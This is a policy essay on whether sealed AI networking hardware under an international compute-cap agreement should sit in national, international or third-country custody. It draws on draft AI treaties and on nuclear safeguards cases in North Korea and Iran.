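# Who should hold sealed AI hardware: national, international or third-country custody

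## What would be stored, and what does it mean to hold it?

States could back an agreement to limit the training of large AI models by putting some of their AI hardware in sealed storage. Each state would remove the equipment that connects its AI chips into a single machine, lock it away, and let outsiders seal the crates or doors. The chips could stay where they are and keep running existing models. No state or international body operates such a store, and there seems to be no detailed published design for one. There is a small technical literature on restricting the links between chips, and a much longer record, mostly nuclear and financial, of states placing valuable or dangerous property in custody. That record is relevant to the choice of custodian, which could be the state that owns the equipment, an international body or a third country.

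### The cluster and its wiring

Developers train a large AI model on a cluster of tens of thousands of chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), all working on one task. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a data-centre design in which a single network can connect hundreds of thousands of these chips. In each training step, groups of chips, each holding a copy of the model, use different portions of the training data to compute gradients, which indicate how to adjust the model's internal numbers. The groups then exchange their gradients so that every copy receives the same combined adjustment before the next step begins.

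Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, give a sense of how tight this coupling is. On the cluster they describe, at Meta, a normal step takes about 20 seconds. Under the conventional method one failed GPU halts all the others. At 100,000 GPUs they expected a failure every 18 minutes and needed up to ten minutes to restart, which would leave the machine doing useful work 44% of the time. (Their paper presents a way round this.)

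The exchange runs over network cards, optical transceivers, switches and cables. A network card connects a server to the network, a transceiver turns electrical signals into light and back, and a switch forwards data from one cable to another. Meta's cluster has three layers of switches. The lowest joins the GPUs in a rack, the next joins racks into a zone, and the top joins the zones of a building and links that building to its neighbours. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026), NVIDIA's 2026 design uses two network cards per GPU and has another nine switch trays inside each 72-GPU rack. At that ratio, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would contain 200,000 network cards.

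None of this gear is expensive compared with the chips. *ACOS* (2026), a paper on optical switches, lists a 64-port switch at $30,000 and a transceiver at $1,100. If half the ports on each switch face the chips and every chip has one link, 100,000 chips need about 3,100 switches in the lowest layer, which would cost about $94 million. The chips would cost $2.5 billion at $25,000 each, the price that *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives for NVIDIA's H100. This rough estimate leaves out the upper layers, the transceivers and the cards. Because the gear costs so much less than the chips, a state gives up relatively little property by handing it over, but it could also try to buy a second set. A store would therefore be of little use unless the agreement also covered new production and sales.

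### Why the chips can still serve models

Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, puts much less load on the network because each copy of the model takes in and produces text without needing anything from the other copies. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (July 2026), Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated the size of this difference for one node, meaning a group of chips big enough to hold a copy.

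Their example for training is DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its gradients come to about 1.3 trillion bytes, which a node must both send and receive at every step. If a step takes ten seconds, that is 2.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> bytes a second, which they round to 10<sup>11</sup>. For inference, they assume a node of 72 GPUs, each handling at most about 10,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second. At two bytes a token, that is roughly 1.4 million bytes a second, which they round to 10<sup>6</sup>. Training therefore needs about 100,000 times as much traffic between nodes as inference.

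They also measured the data rates on two nodes with two GPUs each. Training averaged around a gigabyte a second and inference around ten kilobytes, which is the same ratio. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that four older GPUs running small models are very different from a production cluster. Scher and Thiergart (2024) had earlier calculated a larger ratio in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They estimated 131 gigabytes a second for training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and 85 kilobytes a second for serving it, a factor of 1.5 million. The two estimates are not independent, since Scher supervised the later project. But both rest mainly on the size of a model and the size of a token, which anyone can check, and a tenfold error in either direction would not change the conclusion.

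Both works propose slowing the links between groups of chips while leaving the networking gear in place. Removing the gear is a cruder way to do this. Scher and Thiergart note that simply unplugging cables would work, though perhaps not as a desirable long-term solution. A state could not remove all the gear, because large transfers would then take too long. At Scher and Thiergart's suggested limit of one megabit per second, loading the Llama model onto its chips would take about 75 days, so they would allow an occasional fast connection for large transfers. A realistic store would presumably hold most of the fast gear and leave a slower network behind.

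Low-communication training weakens the premise. Groups of chips exchange updates less often, so a developer can manage with much slower links by using more chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has already trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way across four US regions. Switches built into racks also weaken the premise. NVIDIA's newest racks join 72 GPUs so closely that they can work as one accelerator, and the same links speed up inference, so removing them would damage the use that the agreement meant to allow.

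Another doubt is whether a limit on traffic would stop reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. This method consists largely of inference, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave the question open. It is therefore safe to claim only that, with the gear in storage, training a large new model from scratch would be much slower or much more expensive.

### Caps, breakout time and seals

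The agreement behind such a store would contain a compute cap, a limit on the computation that anyone may use to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on the kind of numbers that AI chips handle. Rahman lists the thresholds that governments have written into law so far. A US executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and California's SB 53 imposes transparency duties above 10<sup>26</sup>. These thresholds trigger obligations but don't ban training. Caps appear only in proposals, such as a 2025 draft international agreement that would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

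Most work on enforcing a cap concerns verification, which Scher and Thiergart define as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Storage would instead delay a violation. The relevant measure is breakout time, the time from a state's decision to break an agreement until it has the capability the agreement was meant to prevent. Here, that is the time needed to retrieve the hardware, reinstall it and complete the training run. In the model Rahman uses, the practical limit on a run is about four and a half months at current rates of progress, because a longer run would be outperformed by one that started later with better hardware and software. Storage that added a few days would therefore barely change breakout time, while storage that added several months might double it.

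Nuclear planners have thought about delay of this kind for decades under the name of de-alerting. Bailey and Barish (1998), in *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, who were critical of the idea, define it as taking steps that significantly increase the time required to launch an armed missile or other delivery vehicle. One such step is to keep warheads and missiles apart. Blair, in *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, compared several degrees of separation:

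- Flipping a safety switch in each American missile silo, along with a comparable measure on submarines, would add about 24 hours for most of the force.
- Storing warheads in empty silos or launch tubes next to their missiles would add days to weeks.
- Moving them to central depots on land would stretch the time for the bulk of the arsenal to weeks and months.

Blair favoured the depots, but very cautiously, because concentrated stockpiles make a tempting target. If one side secretly rearmed even a few missiles, it could threaten everything the other side had in storage. Blair therefore wanted inspectors to account for every warhead before the move was complete.

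Storing parts separately is ordinary practice for nuclear weapons, at least under national control. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's announcement of its yearbook, counts about 9,745 warheads in military stockpiles in January 2026. About 4,012 of them were on missiles or with aircraft, and the rest were in central storage. The practice is also easy to abandon, as India's case shows. Analysts long assumed that India kept its warheads away from its launchers in peacetime, but the yearbook, as quoted in Gulf News' *Watchdog links deployed warheads to India's growing submarine deterrent force*, now estimates that India has deployed 12, mostly in connection with its submarines. India needed nobody's permission to do this because its own forces held both parts.

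The comparison between warheads and networking gear holds for the delay but much less well for the danger. A handful of hidden warheads could decide a war, while a cheat would need thousands of hidden switches to gain much. However, warheads, unlike switches, can't be replaced by ordering from a commercial supplier.

A seal lets outsiders rely on a store that they do not guard. Inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civil nuclear material, use passive seals no larger than a coin. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* explains that an inspector can seal a container or the hatch to a room and come back years later to see whether anyone has opened it. Inspectors can check the newest version on the spot, using dedicated software and reference photographs, and the IAEA plans to replace all of its traditional copper and brass seals with it. A passive seal has no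 power supply and raises no alarm, so if the next inspection is six months away, tampering may go undiscovered until then. Active seals and cameras can report tampering sooner, but none of these devices can stop people who have the keys from opening the door.

### Five functions of custody

"Holding" the hardware involves several jobs, which an agreement can assign to different parties. The depositor is the state whose hardware is stored, even if the hardware belongs to its companies. The host state is the state where the storage site is located.

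Title is legal ownership. It can stay with the depositor while somebody else has possession. In AI it would often start with a company such as Microsoft or Meta, so a government would first have to buy the hardware or compel its surrender. Territory determines whose courts and police can reach the building. Physical guard means the people who control entry and hold the keys. Control of release is the right to decide whether the hardware may leave, normally by judging whether a release condition is met. Such conditions could include the end of the agreement or a proven violation by another party. The last function, transport, is easy to overlook, but a depositor with a perfect legal claim still needs a carrier, an open route and possibly access to a neighbour's airspace.

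| Function | National custody | International custody | Third-country custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Depositor or its companies | Depositor or the international body | Usually the depositor or its companies |
| Territory | Depositor | Any state that agrees to be host | A state that is neither the depositor nor its main rival |
| Physical guard | Depositor | Usually the host state | Host state |
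| Control of release | Depositor, while outsiders monitor the seals | International body | Whoever the custody terms name, often the host state |
| Transport | Depositor, inside its own borders | A carrier acting on the body's authority | A carrier crossing at least one border with the host's consent |

The columns can overlap because different rows define each arrangement. Custody is international if an international body controls release, wherever the goods are. It is third-country if a third country provides the territory and guards, whoever owns the goods or controls their release. One store can therefore be both, as with the IAEA's uranium bank in Kazakhstan, where the agency owns the material and the host country has no claim to it. An international body could also hold the right to release goods that the depositor keeps and guards in its own warehouse. That would legally be international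 custody, but in a crisis it might work much like national custody.

Two practical tests are therefore more useful than the labels. The first is who could seize the hardware, meaning take or withhold it in breach of the custody terms. The depositor might break the seals and remove its property. A host state might refuse to return it, under pressure from a rival or for its own reasons, and an outside power might take the building by force. Moving the store away from the depositor makes it harder for the depositor to seize the hardware but exposes it to the other two risks.

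The second test is retrieval time, the time from a request or seizure until the gear works again in a cluster, including transport, unloading, cabling and testing. Lawful and forced retrieval need separate estimates. A depositor will want lawful retrieval to be quick, in case the agreement collapses or a rival cheats, while the other parties will want forced retrieval to be slow. National custody offers the least room to satisfy both, because the same crews and trucks would move the gear with or without permission, and the only delay a lawful request need add is the agreement's notice period.

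## What do draft AI agreements say about who holds the hardware?

The most detailed draft agreement on limiting AI would leave the hardware with the states and companies that already have it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. The agreement is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, defined as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and regulate where chips may be, how they may move and what happens to them when a state leaves. Scher and colleagues say many of the numbers are guesses that need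 more study.

An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and approve movements of chips, subject to a veto by any council member. No article appoints a custodian, so who holds the hardware has to be inferred from the rules on siting, transfer, shutdown and withdrawal.

### Sites, owners and transfers

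The draft applies to any "covered chip cluster", a set of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would own a covered cluster. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked to work on the same task. Because sharing a location is enough, a data centre that sent all its fast networking gear to a storage site would still be a covered cluster, and inspectors would keep monitoring its chips.

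Each party would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find its covered clusters, list them and bring them into declared facilities. Most chips would be documented and monitored by camera without being moved. A large data centre could stay in place and in private ownership if inspectors could secure and monitor it. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into bigger facilities, where their owners would keep title and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could also buy chips outright. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take them by eminent domain and pay compensation.

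The 120 days look optimistic. A timetable in the draft's appendix has authorities registering clusters of about 100 chips on day 100 and clusters of 16 only in the second year. Moving chips could take even longer, because the receiving sites might need new buildings.

Declared sites must be open to physical inspection. The draft suggests, as an example, that a verification team should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If a party spreads its chips over too many sites to monitor, the technical body can require it to consolidate further. Military and intelligence data centres would have more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. This concession may be necessary to get states to sign, but outsiders would have the least access to the hardware that a government controls most tightly.

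A party that wants to move AI chips, at home or abroad, must give 14 days' notice and wait for the technical body's approval. Inspectors may watch the move. In an emergency, a party may move chips first and report it as soon as practicable. Broken chips count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction, which should stop a state from writing off chips on paper and keeping them.

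The draft's transfer rules fit networking gear badly because they mention only AI chips. The draft defines "AI hardware" more widely, to include networking equipment, power supplies and cooling, and uses that term for hardware that a party must switch off or relinquish. Each party's register, updated every 90 days, must list the interconnects belonging to its chips, so inspectors would know roughly what gear a site ought to contain. But as the text stands, a state could send a truckload of switches from one data centre to another, or buy more of them abroad, without notifying anyone. Scher and colleagues leave it to a future annex to define the "relevant hardware" whose production inspectors would monitor, and negotiators could include switches there. An agreement that relied on stored networking gear would also need to apply the notice and approval rules to the gear itself.

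### Switching the hardware off

Inspectors would continuously check each declared site's chip use with cameras, power and network measurements, and repeat runs of declared work. If the technical body decided that these methods couldn't give enough assurance, the party would have to turn the hardware off. Inspectors, or devices that the body has approved, would then keep confirming that it stays off.

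Shutdown is the closest the draft comes to sealed storage, but the switches would stay in their racks with the cables attached. A government that expelled the inspectors could have the cluster running again as soon as its engineers had restarted and tested it. Shutdown would also stop the chips from serving existing models, which storing the networking gear instead is meant to avoid.

The technical body could instead restrict the bandwidth between chips. Scher and Thiergart worked out how such limits might operate, aiming to make a large training run take about 100 times as long. Their method relies on random inspections, cameras that would show anyone altering the connections, and supply-chain monitoring to prevent tampering with the approved slow cables. All of this happens inside the data centre, and their scheme includes no separate place for the fast network.

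Scher and colleagues calculated how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the banned level of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at half their peak speed. Sixteen H100s would need two years, 10,000 a little over a day, and 100,000 less than three hours. At the same rate, 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a hundred times larger, in about 12 days. A state that kept a large cluster intact on its own territory could therefore do a lot of prohibited training before other governments had agreed on a response, although a real run also needs data, code and preparation, and crossing the threshold would not necessarily produce superintelligence.

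Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of the chips altogether but decided against it, partly because existing AI is useful and partly because access to chips would be a reason to join the agreement. They compare this incentive with the bargain under which states without nuclear weapons may have nuclear material if they accept IAEA inspections. They also think authorities can track chips and verify their use.

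They acknowledge that as long as chips exist, breakout time may be too short, because a state that decided to break the agreement might succeed before others could intervene. If the world decommissioned its chips and the factories that make them, such a state might need a decade or more. They hope that strong verification, backed by governments willing to enforce the rules, would compensate for the shorter breakout time, but they concede that their balance of costs and benefits may not be the best one.

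Putting the networking gear in storage would be a compromise between these positions. It would add far less than a decade to breakout time, but the delay could still matter if the alternative is a cluster that only needs to be restarted.

### What a departing state would give up

Under the withdrawal article, a state that leaves the agreement would have to give up its covered hardware or disable it. A party may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording that Scher and colleagues took from existing arms-control treaties, and it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must either move all its covered clusters out of its territory and into "Executive Council-approved control" or make them permanently inoperable. The same applies to other assets that could help to build superintelligence, such as advanced chip-making equipment. Officials from the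 technical body and the council's members would supervise.

The article does not specify who would take the hardware or where it would go. It also leaves open who would own it, whether anyone would pay for it, and whether the state could have it back if it rejoined. Because the article refers to clusters and "ASI-enabling assets" and does not use the wider term "AI hardware", it may not cover networking gear, and a departing state might argue that it could keep its switches.

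Under these terms, a state would keep its hardware while it stayed in the agreement and lose it on leaving. By contrast, someone who puts property in safekeeping normally gets it back when the arrangement ends, and a state would probably want its hardware released if it withdrew. A departing state would also have to hand the hardware over when it had the least reason to cooperate, with the clusters still on its own soil. If that state were the United States or China, it could presumably use its council veto to block any custodian it disliked.

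Parties would have to make up for this by force. As a last resort, the draft allows them to sabotage, seize or destroy hardware that a state is using to pursue superintelligence, even if that state has withdrawn. The council could also order a party to relinquish hardware after a violation, but the draft again does not specify who would receive it. Scher and colleagues say their exit terms go beyond any they readily found in earlier treaties. They also note that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

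The commentary lists stronger options for states that worry about withdrawals. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or new chips could require permission from several governments to keep working. States could also move key AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. The commentary gives this last option one sentence and specifies no terms. It also makes the third country an enforcer, whereas a depositor would want a custodian obliged to return the hardware when the release conditions were met.

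### Other proposals on possession and release

Operating licences could give outsiders some control over hardware they don't hold. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a second processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could report what the chip is doing or block certain operations. In one version, each bloc of states would issue operating licences for the other bloc's chips, which would stop working if the licences ran out. Aarne and Petrie expect states to use this power mainly as leverage in negotiations.

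Under Aarne and Petrie's scheme, chips would mostly stay with their current owners. Existing chips lack the extra processor, so officials would use manufacturers' records to take a census of them, enter them in a register and make random visits to check that the registered owners still had them. Some would be sent back for retrofitting. Aarne and Petrie think the census could cover nearly all the chips, because a few multinational companies own most of them, but they concede that a government could press its companies to falsify their records.

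Licences compare well with a store on retrieval time, because a willing licensor could restore a rival's chips without moving anything. If the licensor refused, the rival would have to break into the enclosures. Aarne and Petrie do not expect the first enclosures to be fully secure against someone with unrestricted access to the chips, which a state would have if it kept them in its own buildings. Scher and colleagues estimate that good mechanisms of this kind would take two to five years to develop. Crates and seals are available now, so a store might be most useful during that interval.

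*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which the compute cap could safely rise. If the parties could not agree on these conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. Applied to stored hardware, this would mean handing it over before anyone had written the main condition for its release. Scher and colleagues suggest some possible conditions, including a research field with years of success at making AI systems safe, but they also leave the details open.

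Finke would let a party withdraw on four months' notice. This figure assumes that a state outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a run at the permitted limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest such data centre so far took around four months to build, so the notice period is meant to give members time to stay ahead. The 12 months in the draft by Scher and colleagues serve nearly the opposite purpose, as the coalition would use them to make sure the departing state had no dangerous hardware left. Stored hardware would complicate Finke's calculation. If a depositor could collect its hardware only when the notice expired, it would need more time to transport and install it, and the outsider's data centre might already be running.

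Finke also assumes that members cannot switch off each other's hardware, which would leave reputation as the main reason for a great power to keep its word. The recommended terms do not mention who holds the hardware during the agreement or after it.

The wider literature doesn't cover possession either. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the enforcement and verification measures in eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations, and five would restrict the bandwidth or latency of connections. Only the draft by Scher and colleagues would consolidate chips in monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten have no category for who holds the hardware and explicitly leave out questions of sovereignty.

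This affects their conclusion that consolidation is enough to prevent violations at monitored sites. They reason that, as a last resort, the operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. However, the operator would normally be a company under the jurisdiction of the state where the facility stands. That state's government could make a cheating company cut the power, but if the government itself were cheating, it could order the company to leave the power on.

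They expect enforcement to fail first in the search for hidden hardware. They cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It had identified which facilities housed the chips for only 15% of the total, though it had looked only for large facilities. Networking gear would probably be harder to trace, because ordinary data centres use it too. Any custodian, national or foreign, can hold only the hardware that states declare or inspectors find.

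### National custody by default

There seems to be no published design for a networking store, and nobody seems to have proposed placing AI hardware of any kind in the custody of an international body or a neutral state. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a shared data centre that rival states would verify together. It would run compliance checks without exposing anyone's secrets. The states' own data centres would receive verification hardware but otherwise stay as they are. Aarne and Petrie mention the more ambitious idea of concentrating all frontier AI development in one international project, and call it a significant political demand.

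Some frontier hardware may end up in third countries for commercial reasons. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* treats ownership, location and conditions in the host country as security risks rather than ordinary siting decisions. A depositor would face similar risks with a foreign store, although these data centres are meant to be used, and their hosts are not guarding the equipment for the parties to an AI agreement.

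National custody is therefore the default, though mostly because the proposals do not discuss the alternatives. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives an international body some legal control, since a party would need approval to move its chips and would have to switch them off on demand. But the party or its companies would keep the land, the guards and usually legal title to the chips. A government could seize the hardware just by refusing to comply, and retrieval time would be close to zero for any hardware still in its racks.

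Any other arrangement would need consent, above all from the United States and China. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. The researchers hoped to build on a 2024 understanding between the two countries that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons. In July 2026, Finke still described efforts to reach an international agreement on limiting AI as at a very early stage.

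## What has happened when a state kept its own sealed equipment or material?

Many states keep sealed nuclear material in their own buildings under IAEA monitoring, usually without incident. These cases are weak evidence about national custody because the owners don't particularly want to break the seals. The more useful cases are North Korea and Iran, where the government came to want its property back, and Iraq, where the government lost control of the site. The United States is a different sort of test because it is a nuclear-armed state that let inspectors monitor some of its surplus weapons material.

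### North Korea's fuel rods

In May 1994 North Korea hurriedly unloaded the fuel from its small reactor at Yongbyon. According to an IAEA fact sheet, inspectors had wanted to find out whether this was the reactor's first load of fuel, as North Korea claimed. If it wasn't, the country might already have extracted plutonium from an earlier one. That October North Korea froze the reactor and the plant that could extract plutonium from its fuel, under a deal with the United States called the Agreed Framework. In return it was to receive fuel oil and two power reactors. American technicians packed the used rods into canisters and left them in the reactor's cooling pond, under IAEA seals and cameras.

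The rods stayed in the pond for eight years, a real but limited success. North Korea still denied the IAEA the access it needed to check the country's original declaration of nuclear material. Seals on the pond also could not detect uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb, and in October 2002 the US government reported that North Korea had acknowledged a secret enrichment programme.

The arrangement then collapsed in less than three weeks, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002). On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart its facilities. It asked the agency to remove the seals and cameras, and said it would remove them itself if the agency was slow. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, urged it the same day not to act alone and proposed a meeting of experts. North Korea answered on 14 December that this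 was none of the agency's business, and invited its inspectors to come and collect the seals. ElBaradei then replied that the agency needed time to work out which seals could be removed and which had to stay.

On 21 December North Korea cut most of the seals at the reactor. The next day it cut all the seals at the pond, which held over 8,000 rods, and disabled the cameras. By 24 December it had done the same at the plutonium extraction plant. On 27 December it told the inspectors to leave, and the last two were due to go on the 31st. The IAEA later recounted that they took the cut seals home.

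North Korea gave ten days' notice before it touched the pond, then acted quickly. According to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Moves Fuel to Reopened Reactor* (2002), it had moved about 1,000 fresh rods to the reactor by 26 December. By the end of January, American satellites had reportedly detected trucks on the move, and Wolfsthal (2003), in *Getting Back to Go*, was working out how the country could use the stored rods. North Korea later said it had finished extracting their plutonium by the end of June 2003. The American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker saw the empty pond in January 2004. If North Korea's account is right, it had usable plutonium about six months after cutting the seals. It carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006.

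The two sides also disagreed about which agreement required the seals. ElBaradei argued that North Korea's safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty required them, whatever happened to the Agreed Framework with Washington. North Korea insisted that the freeze came only from the Agreed Framework, so the inspectors' job ended with it. The IAEA had the better legal case, but North Korea controlled the site. An AI agreement could at least avoid this ambiguity by specifying whether the seals stay on if the rest of the agreement fails.

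### Iran's centrifuges

Iran's store is the closest parallel to a store of networking gear because it held equipment. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate the isotope needed for reactor fuel or bombs. One machine achieves very little, so engineers connect many with pipes into cascades, such as the 164-machine cascades Iran tested at Natanz. Like AI chips, centrifuges do important work only when connected. However, Iran stored the machines as well as much of the pipework, and an AI store would take only the connections.

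The store was part of the 2015 nuclear deal (the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action) between Iran and six powers, including the United States. According to SIPRI, Iran agreed to cut its installed basic IR-1 centrifuges from nearly 20,000 to about 6,100. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* puts the number installed in 2013 at more than 18,000. These figures imply a surplus of roughly 12,000 to 14,000 machines.

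Iran dismantled its IR-1 centrifuges quickly. World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* cites an analysis showing that crews removed 4,112 of them from one hall at Natanz in about four weeks, or 147 a day. They removed the more advanced IR-2m machines at only six a day. Iran moved all of this equipment to Hall B of the same enrichment plant.

The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) lists what Iran had done by 16 January 2016, when the deal took effect. Iran had stored the surplus centrifuges, their pipework and some of the equipment for drawing off enriched uranium in Hall B. It had gone further with a few items, including one test cascade, which it disabled by removing the rotors and electrical systems and injecting epoxy resin into the pipes. It had also removed the core vessel from an unfinished reactor at Arak and filled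 the vessel's openings with concrete.

Disabling equipment is harder to reverse than storing it, but a state that disables one set may secretly have another. In January 2019 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on television that Iran had secretly bought duplicates of the reactor tubes that it filled with concrete. The inspectors had correctly verified that the reactor vessel was disabled, and had no reason to know about the spares.

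The store worked for several years. In November 2016 the IAEA (2016) reported that every stored centrifuge had remained under continuous monitoring and that inspectors could enter the relevant buildings daily on request. Iran had a year to bring over the surplus machines from Fordow, its other enrichment plant, and Amano (2017) confirmed in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran Concerning Centrifuge Removal* that it had met the deadline. The deal also included a limited release condition, under which Iran could take machines out to replace ones that had failed, and inspectors checked that it used them for this. Some of the seals were electronic and could report their status to inspectors at the site.

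President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018. Iran kept to its commitments for another year and then began dropping them one at a time. Press TV (2019), an Iranian state broadcaster, reported that Iran had told the IAEA in a letter of 8 September 2019 that it would refit two test lines for 164 IR-4 and 164 IR-2m centrifuges. Iran had earlier moved the same numbers of both types from the pilot plant to Hall B, so these were presumably the same machines. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019), inspectors who visited on 25 September found that Iran was putting back the pipes and had started to reinstall both types.

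Reinstallation began at most 17 days after notice, when the machines had been in storage for nearly four years. That figure covers only the start of work on about 330 machines, a small fraction of the store. Inspectors watched the retrieval, and it is still the best available evidence of how fast a state can retrieve sealed equipment from its own building.

Whether this was a seizure is debatable. Iran was exceeding the limits it had accepted, but the United States had already left the deal and restored its sanctions. From Iran's point of view, it was taking back its property after the United States had stopped providing the sanctions relief it had promised in return. National custody made this easy, and a state that had deposited AI hardware would want to do the same if its agreement collapsed. The custody terms included no procedure for deciding whether Iran was entitled to take its property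 back.

### When inspectors lost track

The checks that Iran stopped allowing on 23 February 2021 included continuous monitoring to confirm that stored centrifuges either stayed in storage or were used to replace broken ones (IAEA, 2024). Because this monitoring depended on Iran's permission, Iran could end it without breaking into the store.

Two months later, Iran had installed up to 1,044 IR-2m and 348 IR-4 centrifuges underground at Natanz, according to an IAEA report summarised in *Iran Adds Machines at Enrichment Plant Struck by Blast* (Murphy, 2021). Some of these may have come from Hall B, where Iran had stored its IR-2m machines in 2016. Because the monitoring was gone, outsiders had no reliable way to tell.

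The IAEA tried to limit the damage with a temporary compromise. Its cameras at other sites kept recording, but the recordings stayed in Iran under seal, which put the evidence in national custody as well. The IAEA (2022) said it hoped to use the recordings to reconstruct the missing period if Iran returned to the deal. In June 2022 Iran asked the agency to remove all the equipment it had installed for the deal, and inspectors removed it, including 27 cameras, over three days (IAEA, 2023).

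Seals still did some good during this period. On 4 April 2022 Iran told the IAEA that it had moved machines for making centrifuge parts from a workshop at Karaj to Natanz. Inspectors went to Natanz the same day and found the seals on the machines intact, which, as the IAEA noted, showed that the machines were not running. Later that month, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran confirms it has moved centrifuges for nuclear enrichment to underground site*, the agency installed cameras and removed the seals so that the machines could start work. The cameras were removed two months later. The episode shows that a seal can support an orderly release, even between parties on bad terms, as long as the owner prefers to cooperate.

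New production was a bigger problem than the old store. On 24 September 2019 inspectors found that Iran had begun making centrifuge rotor tubes with carbon fibre they were not monitoring. By the spring of 2025, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed in 125 cascades, including the IR-6, which it had only been testing on a small scale in 2016. Iran had about as many machines running as before the deal, and better ones, and it had probably built many of them since. A store of switches could fail in the same way if the owner bought or built replacements, even with the seals still on.

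Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) concluded that the strikes had destroyed or disabled all of the nearly 22,000 installed centrifuges. Satellite images suggested direct hits on the underground halls at Natanz. Hall B is part of that plant, so anything still stored there may have been destroyed, but inspectors have not returned to check. The institute's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) stresses that inspectors also don't know how many centrifuges Iran had built but never installed.

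A year after the strikes, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) stated that the agency could not provide any information on Iran's current centrifuge inventory. The agency attributed this to losing access to the centrifuge workshops in February 2021. Until the day before the strikes, inspectors could still closely estimate Iran's uranium stock, which included 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, most of the way to weapons grade.

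The difference comes from the legal basis for the monitoring. Iran's treaty obligations cover nuclear material and remained in force after the deal ended. The checks on stored and newly made centrifuges were based on the deal alone, so they ended with it. Networking gear would be in the same position as the centrifuges, because no standing treaty requires states to account for it.

The position had not improved by late 2026. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 they still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (2026) reported the same month that inspectors had inspected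 only one site in the previous quarter, the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

Satellite imagery is a poor substitute for inspections. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the agency could see by satellite regular traffic near tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. It could also see activity at Natanz and Fordow, but couldn't tell what it was for. Iran argued that normal inspections were impossible while it was under threat of attack. The IAEA replied that a legal duty can't depend on the removal of perceived threats. The agency is right about the treaty, but a government that expects air strikes has an obvious motive to hide its equipment. On the first day of the bombing, Iran's foreign minister wrote that the country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials.

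### Explosives at Al Qaqaa

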